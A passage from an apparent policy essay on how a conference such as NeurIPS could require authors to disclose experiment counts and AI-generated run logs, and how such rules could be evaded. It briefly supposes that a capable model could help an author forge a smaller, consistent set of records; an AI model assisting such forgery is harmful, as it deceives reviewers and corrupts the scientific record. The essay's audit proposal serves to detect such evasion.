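A reviewer who broke the ban saved some time, and the experiment suggests that the choice of policy barely affected decisions, whereas an author who hides 292 of 300 experiments may get a false result published. But the survey is a good reason to avoid a rule that begins with a vague question, such as whether AI did "most" of the research. An author could answer "no", perhaps half believing it, and be exempt from the log requirement altogether.

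A rule for all experimental papers would be harder to evade. Every author would report how many configurations they tried and how they selected among them, and would keep whatever run records their tools produce. NeurIPS would then request those records from a random sample of authors and from any whose papers reviewers had questioned. Auditors would need to accept fewer records from people who work by hand. An author who had secretly used an automated system would have to produce its logs or forge a smaller, consistent set. A capable model could help with the forgery, so it would be worth having authors deposit fingerprints of their records, preferably timestamped while the experiments were running.
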